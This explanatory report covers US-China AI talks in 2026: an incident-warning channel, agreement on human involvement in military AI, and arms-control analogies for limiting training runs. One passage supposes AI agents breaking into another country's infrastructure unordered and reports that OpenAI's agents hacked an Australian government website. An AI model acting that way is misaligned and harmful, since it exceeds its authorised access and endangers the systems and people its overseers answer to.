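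At the September summit, the two sides nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to continue their dialogue, with another exchange by November. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean that either side had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

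InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement didn't say when the channel would open, what would count as an incident, or what each side would have to disclose. The idea is still useful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI's agents had already hacked into an Australian government website. Neither government currently has an obvious way to convince the other that such an intrusion isn't an attack.

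On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

Their governments gave overlapping but different accounts of what they had agreed:

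- Xinhua reported Xi telling Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it. The official Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI.
- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
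- Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The military agreement would cover more than the one in Lima, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or said how much a human has to do, so an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would technically be involved. It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue session they had planned for November.

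Trump's language changed a good deal in two months. In late September he wanted no new guardrails, and by early October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he announced guardrails himself, but he kept the race narrative. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In Shenzhen he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

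There is much less sign that either government has changed its conduct. Officials have met and may be building the warning channel, but neither government has announced that it will cancel a training run, delay a model or admit an inspector because of the talks. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing called the American measures "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

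### Limits that leave room to compete

Bessent's distinction is a sensible basis for some agreements. Rivals can compete for customers while warning each other about accidents, because a war started by a runaway program would help neither of them win the race. They can also share tests for dangerous abilities without revealing how they improve their models. Such steps need little verification, and a country that took them would lose almost nothing if the other turned out to be racing.

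Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons is slightly harder. Each side has its own reasons to do it, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a weaker country losing ground might be tempted to automate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate after a first strike. Inspectors would struggle to find such software, so an agreement would depend largely on each government continuing to think automation unwise.

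The separation does not hold for the riskiest work, which is training the most powerful models and using AI to improve AI. That work may also decide who leads, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion thinks it will decide everything. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. This fits the models of racing in which a leader with a comfortable gap can be more cautious, but that confidence is a fragile basis for talks, because another release like DeepSeek's could remove it in a week.

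Nuclear arms control suggests how a limit on AI might start and what could go wrong. In 1972 the Americans and Soviets limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and kept competing in almost everything else. Both then fitted more warheads to each missile. Similarly, a ceiling on the largest training runs would push both AI rivals towards better algorithms and many smaller runs. The ceiling might still be worthwhile if it slowed the most dangerous projects by a year or two, but it wouldn't be a permanent solution.

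Neither government is ready to enforce such a ceiling. They would need a shared register of chips, monitoring equipment that both trusted, and inspectors with access to the data centres. Engineers could start on the equipment now without committing either country to a limit. The two governments could also begin by agreeing on what counts as a frontier model. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected them to do so in the first session, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

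American politics could interrupt all this, as it did in 2025. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an analyst who thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises Xi. The new dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves, who say they get on well. If the warning channel has agreed procedures and permanent staff by the time Trump leaves office, it will have a better chance of outlasting him than the Geneva talks had of outlasting Biden.
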